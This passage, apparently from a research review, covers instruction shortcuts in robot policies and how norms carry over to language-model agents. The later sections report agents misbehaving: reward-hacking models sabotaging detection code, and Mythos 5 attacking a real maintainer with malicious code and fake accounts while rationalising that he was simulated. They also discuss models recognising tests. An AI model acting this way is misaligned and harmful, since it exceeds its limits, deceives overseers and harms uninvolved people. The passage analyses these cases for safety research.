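With an instruction shortcut, the words still control the arm, but "pick up the soup" has come to mean something like "go to where the soup used to be". The two meanings lead to the same behavior until someone moves the soup. The policy that reached so few moved objects had succeeded in 96.7 percent of trials on the original tasks, so this is a clear case of a change in meaning that the original tasks did not reveal.

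SmolVLA relied on the scene as a shortcut here, although it never relied on the camera angle in the experiment by Gerigk and colleagues. A model that doesn't rely on one misleading cue may still rely on another.

A word can also become tied to a movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a task in which a robot had to pick up one of two objects, requested by color or by position. During training, "red" went with a downward movement. The researchers then put the red object on top. The model GR00T-N1.6 picked the correct object in 5 percent of trials when the instruction gave a color, compared with 100 percent when a different arrangement was paired with "top" or "bottom". Guessing would have been right half the time, so the 5 percent suggests that the robot was consistently following a wrong rule, not just struggling to tell the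 colors apart.

The same work found this problem with sequences. Models learned to pack a burger and then fries, and to pack a burger and then a drink. When told to pack fries and then a drink, they still tended to start with the burger.

### Two routes from the words to the arm

π0.5 reaches some moved objects, while the other models reach almost none. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues looked at which parts of the image the model connected with the object's name. They found that this connection followed the object to its new place, even though the arm still usually went to the old one.

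To find out why, they blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the action. On the *grounding route*, the words affect how the model processes the image, and the result guides the arm. On the *direct route*, the words affect the arm without going through the image. For this test, they counted reaches more strictly, excluding any that a shortcut could explain.

| What they blocked | Moved objects reached, out of 200 |
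|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 |
| The grounding route | 0 |
| The direct route | 64 |

The model was therefore already using the object's new location, but the direct route usually overrode that information. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials. After training, both routes sent the arm to the same place in those scenes, so success there could not show which route controlled it.

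This experiment changes the computation and measures what the arm does, so it is much better evidence about what a representation is for than the plots and classifiers are. However, it covers a small set of simulated tasks.

### Correcting the shortcut while the robot runs

The same experiment suggests a remedy that needs no new training. The action expert in π0.5 starts with random numbers and turns them into movements in several small steps. Let $v$ be the adjustment it makes at one step, $v_g$ the part of $v$ that disappears when the grounding route is blocked, and $v_d$ the part that disappears when the direct route is blocked. The method replaces $v$ with

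$$\tilde v = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d,$$

with $a = 5$ and $b = 1$. This strengthens the effect of seeing the named object and removes the effect of remembering where it used to be.

With the correction, the share of trials in which the arm reached the right object on the LIBERO tasks with moved household objects rose from 22.0 to 52.6 percent, and full success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 percent. Success on the original tasks fell from 96.7 to 95.2 percent. The arm reached the moved milk in 46 of 50 trials, up from none. The model's parameters hadn't changed, so it must already have had the skill to reach the milk.

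The correction works only if the model can find the object. It didn't help with barbecue sauce, where the model only weakly connected the name to the image. It also helped less when the request changed but the scene didn't, raising success from 29.6 to 34.3 percent.

Strengthening the effect of the whole instruction can backfire. With an earlier method that does this, the arm reached the moved alphabet soup 5 times out of 50, down from 21. The gripper usually closed instead on the butter, which now stood where the soup had been. Making a robot depend more on the words is therefore not enough if the robot has linked those words to the wrong thing.

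A simpler safeguard is to check an instruction before the robot acts. When Jin and colleagues replaced normal instructions with blank, impossible or otherwise invalid ones, OpenVLA produced nearly the same action in 92.7 percent of cases. A separate model that screened the instructions reduced this to 2.8 percent and still let 94 percent of normal instructions through. With more varied wording, the screening model stopped only 78 percent of invalid instructions. Screening also doesn't change which object the policy goes for when the instruction is valid.

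### Changing the training

The most direct remedy is to record several tasks in each scene, so that the images no longer predict the instruction. Lian and colleagues recommend this but note that new recordings are expensive. Their own method uses existing data. It trains the model both with and without the instruction, and favors actions that make the instruction easier to infer than it is from the scene alone. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 55.2 to 66.5 percent. A real robot told which vegetable to pick up succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, up from 71.

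Xu and colleagues found that, compared with π0.5, this method raised success on changed requests from 1 to 48 percent in one set of LIBERO tasks but lowered success with moved objects from 38 to 4 percent in another. They suggest that the policy depended so much on the words that it no longer adapted well to visual input.

Their own method first trains the action expert on images and movements alone, then adds the instructions. Its success rate across all the tests with moved objects and changed requests averaged 27 percent, which is still low but higher than the 14 percent for LangForce and 11 percent for π0.5. Results from different studies are hard to compare, since Xu and colleagues measured about 1 percent for π0.5 on changed requests, while Zhang and colleagues measured 29.6 percent.

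Gerigk and colleagues make the misleading cue harder to use with a method they call *task scrubbing*. During training, an extra classifier is trained to predict the task from the model's visual representations, while the model is trained to change those representations so that the classifier fails. The visual signs of the task keep changing, so the instruction becomes the more reliable guide. The team tested the method on the two tasks with different camera angles.

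| Model | Training | Did the requested task, angles swapped | Went for the task that matched the angle | Success with the original angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Ordinary | 0% | 99% | 70% |
| π0 | Scrubbed | 48% | 0% | 69% |
| π0.5 | Ordinary | 0% | 100% | 66% |
| π0.5 | Scrubbed | 28% | 28% | 45% |
| SmolVLA | Ordinary | 10% | 0% | 62% |
| SmolVLA | Scrubbed | 73% | 0% | 74% |

The third and fourth columns separate the two kinds of failure. Before scrubbing, π0 competently pursued the wrong task. SmolVLA also failed in most trials, but it didn't go for the wrong object, so its failures look more like a lack of capability.

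Scrubbing eliminated the shortcut in π0, but in π0.5 it worked in only two of three training runs. The model from the third run still followed the camera angle about 90 percent of the time. On a real robot, the researchers tied each task to a cup color and a background. When these cues conflicted with the instruction, one small model followed the cues in every trial, but after scrubbing it did the requested task in every trial.

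Each of these experiments involved only two tasks, and the researchers knew which cue was misleading when they tuned the method. Someone who didn't know this would find it harder to choose the right settings, because the problem doesn't appear in the original scenes.

### Reconciling the two sets of results

The egg experiment suggests that a VLA can learn a goal from a different body, but the tests with changed instructions suggest that VLAs often pursue the wrong goal in a familiar body. The experiments measured different things, and the age of the models doesn't explain the contrast, because Kareer and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used π0.5, although with different further training.

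Kareer and colleagues compared two policies on the same task to test whether recordings of people had changed what the robot did. Every egg trial used the same sorting rule, so a policy that sorted by color whenever it saw a bowl of mixed eggs and two cartons could have done well whatever the instruction was. The tests with changed instructions compare two requests in the same scene and measure whether the words determine which one the robot carries out, but they don't require the robot to learn anything from another body.

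Both results can be true, because a sorting rule can pass from people to a robot and become attached to the sight of the eggs instead of to the instruction to sort them. Such a robot might keep sorting by color after someone asked it to put all the eggs in one carton. The egg experiment neither shows that it would nor rules it out.

The tests on new robots leave a similar gap. Zha and colleagues changed the body but did not report results for different requests in the same scene, while the tests that changed the request kept the same body. To cover both, researchers could record people sorting the same eggs under two instructions, one asking for brown eggs on the right and the other asking for them on the left. If they gave a robot each instruction equally often, a policy that relied on the scene alone would be right only half the time. Repeating the test on a robot missing from the training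 data would show whether the policy still followed the right rule for each instruction in a new body.

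## Language models trained in conversation and used as agents

A language model can act on the world without a robot by writing commands that a computer carries out. An agent's embodiment includes the actions it can take and their effects, so giving a chat model tools in effect gives it a new body.

Developers teach a model many of its norms through conversation, where its only action is to reply, and a person usually reads the reply before it has any effect. The same model may later run programs, edit files and send messages for hours, and some of those actions can't be undone. A norm such as "don't harm people who have nothing to do with the task" then has to apply to these actions as well as to the model's replies.

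Suppose someone asks a model whether it may delete a colleague's files to make room on a shared disk. The question says whose files they are, and the model says no. Later the same person asks it to free up some space, and 40 steps into the job it finds a large folder. Nobody has mentioned that the folder belongs to the colleague, so the model has to find that out and then leave the folder alone, even if that means not finishing the job. Training on conversations alone can't distinguish a model that has learned to say what is acceptable when asked from one that has learned to do only what is acceptable, because both earn the same approval. The training of the simulated agents that learned proxy goals was ambiguous in the same way.

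### Safety training that worked only in chat

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In one test, when asked to help with research on detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

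The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterward it behaved well in chat-like tests, but the misconduct persisted in *agentic* tasks, where it worked with tools over many steps. Anyone who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

Three remedies worked: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*, which told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Inoculation prompting cut the later misconduct by 75 to 90 percent, although the model still cheated almost every time. This is probably because cheating with permission breaks no norm, so the model doesn't learn to be the kind of agent that breaks norms.

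More varied safety training is the most directly relevant to transfer. It adds cases in which good answers alone aren't enough, much as moving the coin in CoinRun added cases in which going right wasn't enough. However, the researchers set out to produce a model that cheated, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training leaves such a gap.

### A key without a door

Earlier training can also give a model a tendency that no one intended to teach. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model GPT-OSS-20B small mazes written as text and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The model could see the whole maze.

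In one version, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 percent of them. Some of those pickups may not have lengthened the route, if the key lay on a shortest one, so the model's mistakes are more informative. About 97 percent of its moves were optimal, and 75 percent of the rest went toward the key.

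In another version, two routes were equally short and one had a key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs, compared with 75.5 percent in the same mazes without a key. With about 100 pairs of runs, that difference could easily be chance.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always suppress this association. The agents described earlier that collected more keys than they needed had learned to do so from rewards in similar mazes. If the conjecture is right, this model learned its association from a different source. But the prompt also explained the symbols for keys and doors, which may have suggested that the key mattered. Giving the key a meaningless name while keeping the same explanation would help distinguish these causes.

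Most of the model's mistakes in ordinary mazes were probably capability failures rather than the result of a wrong goal. The researchers trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to reconstruct the maze as the model seemed to represent it, including the positions of the walls and the goal. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. In those cases the model was apparently heading for the right goal but had represented the maze inaccurately. The detours toward the key are a small case of pursuing a wrong goal, and they added only a few steps.

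### The July 2026 incident

A much more serious case arose in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests what advanced models can do. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked the company's model Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests are deliberately permissive. The models have access to the open internet, and some safety filters are switched off.

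In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and acted against real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer had no connection with the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model competently pursued the data by means its testers had never meant to allow, so a lack of skill doesn't explain this behavior. Its reasoning described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. It may have kept the norm against harming people but been wrong about who was real, or the norm may have had little influence on what it did.

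Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic judged the conduct severe. The model's faults included overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic had already studied four other incidents, described in its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In those, the testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. A model that believed what the testers told it had some excuse for getting the facts wrong.

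### Telling the model that the target is real

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, to see whether better information would have stopped the model. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text, a summary often replaces the full record of its work during long tasks. The AISI researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real.

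They then either let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns or stopped the task and asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. When the model continued, another program simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet.

With about four clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking at the same rate regardless of the number of clarifications. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only prepared the next step. When the researchers added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, the number fell to 3 of 25.

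In those last two results, the explicit ban usually worked, while facts from which Mythos 5 could have derived the same ban didn't work at all. The model could draw the conclusion when asked, but it didn't use that conclusion to guide its own work. The robots with instruction shortcuts similarly registered where an object was but still reached for its old place.

Other models also showed a gap between what they said and what they did. Of the seven in the main comparison, six often attacked in conditions where they said that doing so would hurt a real person. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of the gap depended partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

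### An honest mistake or a convenient one

Järviniemi and colleagues also read the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the norm apparently never came up.

When the question did arise, Mythos 5 often produced arguments that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that a test must have a solution, so the only route the model had found must be authorized. This is circular because it assumes the attack was part of the test.

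Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favoring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general weakness in reasoning is an unlikely cause. The researchers call the pattern *motivated reasoning* and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. But they had no access to the details of that training and describe their evidence for the cause as indirect.

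Supplying the facts should have corrected an honest mistake about them. In a further test, the researchers gave Mythos 5 all 16 clarifications and asked about the maintainer after each turn of the task. The longer it worked, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although nothing it had found supported this. Its view of the facts seems to have shifted to fit what it was doing. Giving such a model a more accurate description of its surroundings is therefore unlikely to be enough.

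### Whether newer models do better

The replays all started from one incident, so AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had a security task with a stated target and had so far failed to complete it. The researchers counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. When a model held back, they recorded why.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
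|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two models at zero, Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the act wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the act to fail. A lack of capability can therefore look like a norm that has carried over, and a more skilled model with GPT-5.5's attitude might go further. The 8 percent for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, since most of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

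Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they were also much more likely to suggest that their conduct was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point, with improved training as the alternative to test recognition.

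Awareness can also distort results in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed they were real. Its attacks still went beyond its instructions, but the 32 percent figure is a poor estimate of what it would do on the open internet.

### Judgment where instructions run out

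No one can write an explicit ban for every situation an agent may meet. OpenAI gave a similar reason for revising its *Model Spec*, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), it argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

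The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec rests on five values. Being faithful to what people intend comes first, and the others are avoiding harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and care. It keeps firm safety boundaries and a chain of command that settles which instructions apply. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it also adds guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want, and drops much of the detailed advice on style.

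Writing down the values a model should have doesn't give it those values. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of its guidelines and is exploring new ways to train them, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

The choice of examples will matter too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases because their answers are overdetermined, meaning that several considerations support the same answer. If honesty, caution and obedience all lead to the same reply, the example can't show which should take priority when they conflict.

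An experiment could test whether a model carries a norm into agentic work better when it learns the reasons for the norm than when it learns only the rule. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same conversations, adding the rule for one and the reasons for the other. Both copies would then do long tasks with tools, including some that the rule's wording doesn't cover. A third copy, trained on the rule with some agentic examples, would show whether explanations help more than more varied training does.

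The score would have to be based on what the models did, because a model that gives excellent reasons in conversation may have learned to give them without learning to act on them. Mythos 5, for example, could explain why the attack was harmful but continued with it anyway.

### What incidents and controlled tests can each show

The July incident showed that a model would act against a real person on the real internet when nobody had designed a test of its conduct. A simulation can't show this, because a model that behaves badly in one may have noticed that no one could be hurt. Incidents can also expose behavior that testers hadn't thought to look for.

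They are much less useful for estimating how common the behavior is. AISI, as quoted by Willison (2026), found 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two of its challenges. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. These results are compatible because most of the transcripts Anthropic searched probably offered no similar opportunity, but neither gives a rate for ordinary use.

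Incidents also have several causes. The Record reports that AISI urged "caution and nuance" in interpreting its own case. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together quite different failures. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected models to the internet, and AISI had done so deliberately.

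Controlled tests can separate such causes. Only the replays could show that an explicit ban affected Mythos 5's actions and that facts about the maintainer didn't, because they changed the summary and kept the rest of the situation the same. Researchers can also use controlled tests to compare several models in the same situation, which a single incident doesn't allow.

A good result in a controlled test may apply only to the kind of task tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed cases. That is reassuring about coding assistance, but it is little evidence of how a model would behave after hours of failing at a security challenge.

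Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad results seriously even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated, because models sometimes say the same thing during real work. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic from one coding tool, where the files and the people were real.
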